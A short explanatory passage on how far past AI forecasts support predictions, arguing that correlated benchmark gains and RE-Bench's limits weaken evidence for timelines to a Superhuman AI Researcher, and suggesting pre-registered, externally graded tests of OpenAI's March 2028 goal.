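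The four good benchmark forecasts for 2025 may amount to only one or two independent successes, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. A forecaster who is right about the general pace of AI will be right about several benchmarks at once. Epoch AI adds that RE-Bench tasks have quick feedback and rarely involve doing several things at once, unlike real AI research on codebases with millions of lines.

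The record of past forecasts gives good reason to extend coding trends a year or two ahead, and to distrust experts who predict that the trends will stop but don't explain why. It gives much less support for predicting when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, because no past forecast has tested how fast AI gets better at choosing research directions. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 could provide such a test if the company published the tasks and the pass mark beforehand and let outsiders grade the results.
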